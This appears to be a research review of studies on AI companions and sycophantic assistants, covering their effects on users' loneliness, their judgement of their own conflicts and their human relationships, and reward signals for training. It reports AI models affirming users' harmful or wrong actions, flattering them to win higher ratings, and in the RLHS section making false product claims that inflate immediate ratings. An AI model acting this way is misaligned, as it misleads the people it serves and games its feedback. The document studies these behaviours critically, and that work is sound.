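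Students on a waiting list get nothing, so we can't tell from the trial which part of the app helped. It might have been the activities, the daily routine, the expectation of improving or a sense that the app understood them. Kirk, Luettgau and their colleagues ran a harder test, because their control groups also talked to an AI. A developer could test whether feeling understood helps by giving everyone the same activities and varying only how understood the app makes them feel.

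Some people credit AI companions with much larger benefits. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a popular companion app, reported that it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. If even some of them are right, that matters far more than a few points' improvement in mood, and a trial with a cross-section of adults would probably miss it. But these users can't know what would have happened without the app.

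Other evidence about Replika is less favourable. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied the Reddit posts of 3,451 active users for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these users with similar people who used ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI that they mentioned. The estimate in such a study is a difference between two differences:

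$$(\text{users after} - \text{users before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

By this measure, Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and relationships with others, and they expressed more grief.

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and any changes that affected everyone, but not the effect of a crisis that leads someone both to seek out Replika and to write about being lonely. Some of the grief may also have been about the app. De Freitas describes how users mourned when the company removed a feature for erotic roleplay, because many felt the removal had changed their companion's personality. In interviews with Yuan and colleagues, 18 companion users described emotional validation and a chance to build social confidence, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

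Averages can hide harm to a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated checks on more than three million conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. The heaviest users also showed more signs of emotional dependence. Luettgau and colleagues checked for harm to individuals after the 20-minute conversations in their study. In every group, including the one that discussed hobbies, around 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short depression or anxiety questionnaires. The similar rates are reassuring about one conversation, but not about months of heavy use by someone who is already struggling.

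Most of these studies didn't test felt understanding directly:

| Study | Period | Comparison | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warm and cold versions of one AI | Measured weekly, and raised by a warmer manner |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One chat, follow-up after two to three weeks | Chat about hobbies | Not among the ratings they report |
| De Freitas | Single chats and one week | Videos, journaling, a task assistant or a stranger | Measured as feeling heard |
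| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | Texting a student, or journaling | Assumed from the chatbot's design and its empathy scores |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Text and two voices, all ChatGPT | Not a main outcome, though the voices differed in warmth |
| Flourish trial | Six weeks | Waiting list | Not separated from the app's other effects |
| Yuan and colleagues | A year before and after | Other Reddit users | Described by some interviewees only |

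### Judgement

The clearest evidence of harm concerns how people judge their own conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often AI models affirm what users have done or plan to do, then ran three experiments on how this affirmation affects people.

Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

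That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. People affirmed 39% of the actions in the requests for advice, and the models' rate was 48% higher. If that means 48 points, the models affirmed about 87%. They also affirmed the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases, where the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts that the forum condemned. The models affirmed 47% of the harmful acts.

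These rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected what the user did. The typical model clearly affirmed or rejected only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so a rate of 47% means it explicitly affirmed about one in ten of all 6,560. But counting only explicit affirmation may understate the problem, since a model can also imply approval by helping with a bad plan without questioning it.

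In the first two experiments, participants imagined being a person whom most Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read an AI reply that affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Participants in the third experiment discussed a real conflict of their own with a live chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on a seven-point scale after affirmation than after disapproval.

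| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

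The first experiment varied the style of the AI's reply independently of whether it took the participant's side. Half of the participants read a warm, human-like reply with emotional and informal wording, and half read a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it didn't change the effect of agreement. The harm therefore came from the AI taking the participant's side, regardless of its tone.

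Style may still have had a small effect that went undetected. But the estimate for agreement had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, and the estimate for style should have been about as precise, so a much larger effect of style would probably have shown up. Agreement shifted people's sense of being right by 2 points. For the user who fell out with their sister, this suggests that whether the assistant tells them they did nothing wrong matters much more than how kindly it writes.

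Warmth could still do harm indirectly. Cheng and colleagues wrote their warm and neutral replies to take the same position, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it agree with users more.

Telling people that an AI wrote the reply didn't protect them either. They trusted it less and rated it lower than when they thought a person had written it, but being agreed with affected their judgement just as much. The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective. That impression is easy to get, because the models rarely said outright that a user was right. In an example from Stanford (2026), someone asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the pretence seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

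The experiments did not include a neutral reply, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results show the gap between affirmation and disapproval, not how far each moved people from where they started. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been justified in feeling they were in the right. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average, and the difference in their confidence came from the chatbot they got, not the facts of their conflicts. The study also measured intentions straight after one session, not whether anyone later apologised.

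Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), which quotes the letter, Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter one another. A friend might well have taken the user's side against the sister.

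Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had used judgements from strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outside source. Their results also held when they used crowdworkers instead of Reddit users. They accepted that nobody knows whether people close to the user would agree more or less often than strangers.

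Meng's objection applies to the 49% figure but not to the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. If friends flatter just as much, AI is less unusual, but that doesn't make its flattery any better for the person who gets it.

Meng also warned that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathic. Cheng and colleagues pointed to the style experiment, which shows that warmth wasn't responsible for the harm. But they didn't report how understood participants felt, so the experiment doesn't fully answer the concern. People often mistake disagreement for bad listening, so a kind reply that disagrees may still leave some users feeling misunderstood.

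Research on human relationships suggests that the feeling itself needn't cause this kind of harm. In experiments by Reis and colleagues, people who felt understood and valued by someone close to them became less sure that they were right, whereas participants affirmed by Cheng and colleagues' chatbots became more sure. Being understood may make people less defensive, while being told they are right gives them a reason to stop reconsidering, which would explain both results. An experiment could test this by having an AI show that it understands someone's side of a conflict and then either agree or disagree with them. None of these studies combined that design with a measure of how understood people felt.

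Training on users' ratings would push an assistant towards agreement. In the live chats, participants rated the affirming chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher for quality than the disapproving chatbot's, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The confidence interval for the quality ratings implies a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the gap is roughly 0.33 standard deviations. By the same calculation as for the clinicians' replies, a randomly chosen user of the affirming chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. A developer reading individual conversations might not notice such a small advantage, but its effect adds up when reinforcement learning uses thousands of conversations.

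## Does an AI that makes people feel understood draw them away from human support?

An AI that makes people feel understood by agreeing with them can leave them slightly less satisfied with the people in their lives, but no experiment has shown that it makes them see those people less. Some evidence suggests that AI use in general replaces human contact, but it comes mostly from people who use AI for practical tasks, not for company.

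Suppose the user who fell out with their sister would normally tell a close friend about it. An assistant could weaken that friendship in four ways. The user might spend less time with the friend because they talk to the assistant that evening instead. They might see her as usual but feel less need to talk, having already discussed the argument with the assistant. They might expect more of her and find her slow to understand, compared with an assistant that took their side at once. And if she also takes her troubles to an assistant, both of them get less practice in giving support.

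*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that these changes will reinforce each other. Asking someone for empathy is often an imposition, and people who want sympathy often get unwelcome advice, so they will turn to an AI that is always available. The friends they would have asked will be happy to hand over this uncomfortable, tiring work. Researchers have begun to test parts of this prediction.

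### After one conversation

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct tests, five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants in total. Every AI in the studies was GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because models tend to agree with users anyway, the researchers ran the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language.

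Both versions had the same instructions about tone, so the comparison mainly isolates the effect of agreement. It doesn't fully separate agreement from warmth, because validating language is part of what makes a reply warm, and the second pass may have made the neutral version colder. The researchers didn't vary how well the AI grasped a person's situation.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two AIs and rated the support they got. The table gives both results as standardized mean differences.

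| Kind of support | Valued more from a person than from an AI | Provided more by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The sycophantic AI therefore provided more of what people mainly look for from friends and family, without giving them noticeably better information.

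In the third study, 592 people each named a confidant they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with an AI, and then predicted how a talk with the confidant about the same situation would go. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make the confidant understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26).

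These effects are small. If you pick one person from each group at random, the person who used the sycophantic AI will expect more effort about 55% of the time and feel more talked out about 57% of the time. Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

Feeling less need to talk to a friend can be fine if a conversation with an assistant has settled the matter, since the friend can then spend the time on something more enjoyable. But the sycophantic AI in the second study was no more informative than the neutral one, so people may feel finished with a problem because the AI agreed with them, not because they learned more about it. The third study also measured only participants' expectations, not whether they went on to talk to the confidant or how much effort it took.

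### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

For the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,400 American adults that matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and they report results for 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their reasoning, or no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics.

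The researchers wrote topics about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in conversations like these, so the results probably overstate its effect on someone who mostly asks an assistant about spreadsheets.

| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for people over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
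| How much more understood people felt by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points, against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

Ratings in points are on a seven-point scale. People who used the sycophantic AI still felt slightly more understood by humans than by the AI, but the gap had almost closed. This was almost entirely because their ratings of the AI rose, and their ratings of how well other humans understood them hardly changed.

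The result for intellectual humility matters because feeling understood by a partner seems to make people less sure that they are right. If an AI's agreement had the same effect, it would partly offset its own bias. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of such an effect.

Felt understanding also rose slightly over the three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, even though neither had access to earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, it fell, especially with the warmer versions. The results may differ because people tire of an AI's jokes and invented experiences sooner than of its help with a decision.

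The drop in satisfaction is the finding most relevant to human support, but it calls for some caution. The drop was a fifth of a point, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not a main one. They also compared the sycophantic AI only with other AIs on this measure, because the group without AI filled in just the first and last surveys. We therefore don't know whether people who used the sycophantic AI became less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

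### Did the AI raise the standard for friends?

Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI did draw people away from human support. They think the effect depends on how close the AI comes to making people feel as understood as the humans in their lives do, rather than on how understood it makes them feel overall. They support this with a mediation analysis, which De Freitas and colleagues also used to conclude that AI companions reduce loneliness by making people feel heard.

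Let $H$ be how understood someone feels by other people and $A$ how understood they feel by the AI. The gap between them is

$$G = H - A$$

The sycophantic AI shrank the average gap by 0.43 points, from 0.56 to 0.13. The researchers estimate that this lowered satisfaction by 0.079 points, which is 41% of the total drop of 0.19. For those figures to fit together, each point of gap must go with about 0.18 points of satisfaction:

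$$-0.43 \times 0.18 \approx -0.079$$

As in that analysis, only the first number is a causal effect; the 0.18 is a correlation. People whose friends understand them well are usually happier with their social lives, whatever they think of any AI. Since $H$ is part of the gap, the gap will correlate with satisfaction even if $A$ doesn't affect satisfaction.

An invented case shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that satisfaction rises by 0.36 points for each point of $H$ and doesn't depend on $A$, and that $H$ and $A$ vary independently and by the same amount. Half of the variation in the gap then comes from $A$, so each point of gap goes with half of 0.36, or 0.18 points of satisfaction. The analysis would again attribute a loss of 0.079 points to the shrinking gap, although how understood people felt by the AI had no effect on their satisfaction.

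Ibrahim and colleagues report that feeling understood by the AI did not by itself explain the drop. That result fits both their theory that people compare the AI with their friends and the invented case, so the mediation analysis doesn't distinguish between them. To test the theory, researchers would need to change the comparison directly, for instance by reminding some participants of times when a friend had understood them well.

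Because participants were randomly assigned, something about the sycophantic AI must still have left people less satisfied than the neutral one did. Another possible cause is its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate, and which participants were more inclined to act on. Someone who refuses to help a friend because an assistant approved might well get along worse with that friend that week.

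In an additional study of 1,099 people, the researchers ruled out a related explanation, at least for single conversations. Discussing a conflict with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues had found that an AI's agreement affects how people judge their own conflicts, but they compared agreement with disapproval, which is a bigger contrast.

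The same caution applies to people's growing willingness to ask the AI for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 59% of it to feeling understood by the AI, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good. These shares total 141%, so they overlap and don't measure separate contributions. People who feel understood by an AI usually also find it helpful and enjoy talking to it.

Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a reason to blame the AI's agreement more than the feeling of being understood. The warm versions of the AI raised that feeling by about ten points out of 100 without significantly changing people's social health. If feeling understood by an AI always made friends look worse, the trial should have shown some sign of it. But it measured loneliness and social contact, so it might have missed a small drop in how much people enjoyed their friends' company.

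### People choose the AI that agrees

In the fifth study, 500 people described a situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three AIs, which were labelled only A, B and C. Then they picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, and the other two got roughly 25% and 20%.

People who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective. Many people can apparently tell which AI is more objective and which makes them feel understood, and when these are different AIs, most prefer the one that makes them feel understood.

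Choices like these are what developers fit reward models to. The Bradley-Terry model extends to three options if each option's share of the choices is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The sycophantic AI's lead over the others would then be between

$$\ln\frac{54.6}{25} \approx 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{54.6}{20} \approx 1.0$$

A one-point lead wins about 73% of direct comparisons. The lead would probably be even larger if a developer asked users which AI understood them best, since feeling understood was the main reason people gave for choosing the leading AI.

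Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose an assistant's style is unlikely to protect them from sycophancy. Their participants had only three exchanges with each AI, so we can't tell whether people would choose differently after following an assistant's advice for a month.

### Less time with people

People were already talking to each other less before chatbots became common. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people who wore audio recorders in daily life. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. AI assistants can't have caused that decline, though they could add to it.

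In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants draw people away from human support. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

Loneliness fell more in the group that went two weeks without AI, by 0.10 standard deviations. This group also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). The gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with each day grew over the two weeks. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the group that had given up AI was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

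A difference of 0.10 is very small. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would show the better change in loneliness about 53% of the time. Finding any difference is more surprising, because 84% of these people used AI most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

Participants' own accounts help explain it. About 8% described turning to people for things they would normally have asked an assistant, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. 19% said they had looked for more contact in general, and around 42% noticed little or no change. When an assistant answers everyday questions well, people have one less reason to contact each other.

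Even if a developer took felt understanding out of the reward entirely, the assistant could still displace human contact by being useful, without making anyone feel understood.

The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just agreed to live without AI for two weeks may make a point of seeing friends. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6, which probably explains why 86% of the first group finished and only 74% of the second. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot as their main company might have refused, so the results may not apply to the people with the most to lose.

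People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but those who had used it for longer daily sessions before the experiment did not. This casts doubt on the idea that time with AI simply replaces time with people. Perhaps people gradually lose the habit of asking each other for things, however much time they spend with the AI on a given day.

### A year with AI companions

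People who use AI for company have more reason to let it replace human contact. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters that may act as friends, partners or therapists. They managed to survey 439 of these users again about a year later.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to share more about themselves. In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link between AI companionship and lower well-being.

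Their figures don't support "mainly". The table splits each link with well-being into the part that runs through in-person contact and the part that remains. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Involvement with the chatbot | Through in-person contact | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Use for companionship | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.02 | −0.05 |

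In-person contact accounts for only 25% to 30% of each total. The remaining links make up the larger part, and although none was statistically significant, that doesn't mean they are zero.

The researchers also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. A person who had moved to a new city might see few people, feel unhappy and talk to a chatbot more, even though the chatbot hadn't replaced anyone. And 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who did return had initially been less happy and had used chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for such differences, but only for those they had measured.

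### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to answer this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by surveying people repeatedly. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys over a year, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used a chatbot socially, which included asking it for advice on life decisions.

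If loneliness drives people to chatbots, a rise in loneliness should come before a rise in use, and if chatbots make people lonelier, it should come after. Folk and Dunn found both patterns when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who had increased their use felt more isolated four months after that.

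With a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found a link in only one direction. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it. The isolation result may also be a fluke, since it relies on a single question, which is less reliable than a longer scale. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

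Even if people used chatbots before they became lonelier, that wouldn't prove the chatbots caused it. A slowly failing marriage could lead someone to confide in a chatbot in spring and leave them isolated by summer. The surveys asked about events such as breakups and moves, but could miss a gradual change like this. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is fairly strong, because the result held for both measures. It's plausible that chatbots then make them lonelier, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

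Folk has suggested why it might be true. He told 404 Media that people may be talking to an AI instead of a person, when "the person would have been a lot more rewarding."

### A trial that found no overall effect

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. They used random assignment to avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished.

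By the end, the two groups didn't differ in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers friendships, family relationships and belonging. They also gave similar answers when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Replika doesn't seem to have been hard to give up, at least for people who hadn't sought it out.

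The trial was too small to rule out effects like those in the larger studies. With about 78 people in each group, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The groups did differ in one way on days 7 and 14, when Replika users expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company (about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players). By day 21, the difference was no longer significant. Chatting with Replika may have made people want human company more, rather than leaving them feeling talked out, or it may have left them wanting something the chats hadn't given them. The questions asked what people wanted or needed "right now", so the answers fit either reading.

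Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but didn't score higher for social health. These users may have noticed benefits that the scale didn't measure, or people who warm to a chatbot may also give it credit for things it didn't do. If the second explanation is right, users' own reports may overstate how much an AI is helping their friendships.

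### Less practice in giving support

There is least evidence on whether using AI leaves people out of practice at expressing empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues, who mostly favour empathic AI, suggest that people who let an AI express concern on their behalf may become less able or less willing to do it themselves, just as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose the ability to find their way around their own city. They add that AI could instead help people express empathy better, if they use it to make up for their own biases and limits.

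Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, worry more about acquired habits than lost skills. A chatbot replies at once, does as it is told and can't be hurt. People who get used to this may start to treat each other the same way, which the paper calls "norm leakage". For example, the user with the sister might complain to their friend at length without asking about her week. Gu and colleagues cite early experiments that found short-term effects of this general kind, but they only propose that such effects could last.

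An assistant can also help people practice for conversations with others. In an experiment reported by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. They didn't rate it worse than the others did, even when it went differently from the rehearsal, so in this case the AI's supportive manner doesn't seem to have raised their expectations of the other person.

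This suggests that the assistant can lead the user back to their sister by helping them work out how to start the apology. If it only agrees that she was wrong, the user may not go on to talk to her.

### Friction and access

The psychologist Anat Perry makes the strongest case for keeping some social friction, the resistance people meet from one another when, for example, a friend objects, misunderstands or needs persuading. Friction is unpleasant, but it is also how people find out that they have hurt someone or misread a situation. Perry's *In defense of social friction* (2026), a comment in *Science*, responds to evidence that sycophantic AI distorts how people judge and treat each other. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry points out that an AI's flattering comments are easy to miss because they are subtle and people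 enjoy them.

A second reason follows from Perry's earlier argument that a friend's effort shows the friend is likely to be there in future. If an AI makes understanding effortless, people may come to resent the effort that used to show them this.

Inzlicht and colleagues point out that human empathy is limited. People get tired of giving it, avoid giving it to strangers, give more of it to their own ethnic or religious group, and sometimes treat others unfairly to benefit the person they feel for. The researchers saw none of these tendencies when they tried ChatGPT themselves, but this was an informal test of an early model and can't show that current assistants treat all groups alike. The argument about people doesn't depend on that test. Someone disliked by their neighbours can't easily get sympathy from them, and people often tell a machine things they would be afraid to tell another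 person.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people might get used to AI's tireless empathy and think less of the more restrained empathy of humans, which could worsen the loneliness AI was supposed to relieve. Cameron, a coauthor, has since done research that Penn State presents as support for using AI empathy to complement human companionship, not replace it.

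The case for friction is strongest for people who have someone to turn to and who may be partly at fault. They have something to lose if an assistant makes their friends seem slow to understand, and their friends can tell them things an assistant can't know. Most participants in these studies probably had someone to turn to, since even those who used the sycophantic AI rated their social lives at about 5.5 out of 7.

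The case for access is strongest for people who have nobody available, in general or at the moment they need to talk. The experiments on short-term loneliness support this case over an evening or a week. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food. The evidence on longer-term effects for isolated people is poor. Dunn says it is unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that some of them may be more vulnerable to further isolation.

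The limited evidence gives no clear answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, but they may have sought it because they were already unhappy. Guingrich and Graziano found that more vulnerable participants were no more likely than others to feel that Replika had affected their relationships, but only 31 of the Replika users were in that group. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the study's main outcomes over three weeks, but those outcomes didn't include satisfaction with social life.

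An assistant can make support easier to get and help people feel understood without removing the friction of disagreement. An isolated person can benefit from one that is available at three in the morning, writes kindly and grasps what is wrong. If anything, agreement is more dangerous for them than for someone with close friends, because nobody else is likely to tell them that the assistant was wrong.

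## What could be measured instead, and who decides?

Developers could measure whether an assistant understood the user's situation, whether its advice worked, or whether users' lives improved. Most of these measures take longer to collect or cost more than a rating right after a reply, and training could inflate nearly all of them without helping anyone. The companies that train the assistants currently decide how much weight to give users' feeling of being understood relative to these other measures.

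| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | Cost | How training could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's corrections to a summary | Empathic accuracy about the user's view of the situation | Within a minute, before any advice | A little of the user's time | Vague or flattering summaries that nobody corrects |
| Ratings weeks later | The user's opinion once they have acted on the advice | Weeks | Reminders, and many missing answers | Advice that people later feel a need to defend |
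| Ratings after simulated hindsight | An evaluator's opinion after seeing a likely outcome | Minutes | Computing | Advice whose results the simulator predicts too favourably |
| Expert rubrics | Whether a reply meets professional standards | Minutes from a model, days from experts | High for experts, low for a model | Stock phrases that satisfy the checklist |
| Tests for social sycophancy | Whether the assistant protects users' self-image too much | Hours, before release | Low | Bluntness towards everyone, or good behaviour only on posts that look like the test |
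| Satisfaction with human relationships | How users feel about their time with other people | Weeks | Repeated surveys | Praise for the user's friends, or advice to stay in bad relationships |
| Welfare surveys in randomized rollouts | The effect of a whole version on users' lives | Weeks or months | Large samples | Hard to inflate, though reassurance may brighten people's answers |

### Letting the user correct a summary

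The fastest alternative is to measure understanding before the assistant gives advice. In reply to the message about the sister, the assistant would first write a summary: "Your sister told your parents about your job before you were ready. You had a row and regret some of what you said. Now you're wondering whether to cut contact." The user would correct the summary before getting any advice, and fewer corrections would mean higher empathic accuracy. Because the user doesn't yet know what the assistant will recommend, the assistant can't raise its score by agreeing with their plan.

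Counting corrections alone would favour vagueness, because nobody corrects "You're having a hard time with your family." A better score would also count what is missing. Suppose that a summary makes five points, and the user confirms four, deletes one and adds two. Then 4/5 of the assistant's points were right, and it found 4/6 of the points that mattered to the user. The vague summary is entirely right but finds only 1/6 of them. The harmonic means of these shares are

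$$\frac{2}{\frac{5}{4}+\frac{6}{4}} \approx 0.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{6}{1}} \approx 0.29$$

This works only if users add what is missing. Someone who is upset and in a hurry may accept the vague summary, which would then score 1. Developers could ask some users to write down what bothers them most before they see the summary. This is closer to Ickes's method of scoring empathic accuracy, but few people would do it often without pay.

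A language model can't easily judge, on the user's behalf, whether an assistant has understood them. In PERM, Wang and colleagues score the assistant's analysis of the user's situation, but their judge sees only the user's message. The model Suh and colleagues tested predicted users' own empathy ratings weakly, though it did better with more conversational context.

Users may also approve a summary that is unfair to somebody else. A user who feels betrayed by their sister, for example, may see nothing to correct in a summary that says she betrayed them. The score reflects only the user's view of the quarrel. It doesn't measure whether that view is accurate or whether the advice is good. In therapy research, accuracy barely predicted outcomes, although the tests were crude. Developers would need to find out whether a better score leads to better results before they relied on it.

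### Rating the advice after the outcome

A user who asked for advice about phoning their sister may know three weeks later how the call went, and a follow-up survey could ask about it. But many users won't answer, and those who do may be the ones who liked the assistant. They may also have had dozens of other conversations by then, so a single rating has to cover many replies. And someone who has cut off a relative has a reason to believe the decision was right, which may bias their rating.

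In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to get some of the benefit of hindsight without waiting to see how advice turns out. They observe that anyone who rates advice immediately is partly predicting the outcome, and that the conversation itself shapes that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic.

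In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ stands for the facts, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs, $U(s)$ is how well the customer's choice turns out given those facts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possibilities. An immediate rating takes that average using $b$, what the customer believes after the conversation, while a hindsight rating uses $P$, the probabilities from a simulator without access to the conversation. If the assistant makes a false claim about the television, it changes $b$ but not $P$, so the claim no longer raises the rating.

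Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see all the specifications, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. A language model playing the customer compared two such conversations and picked the better one. In ordinary training it did this straight away, while in RLHS it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

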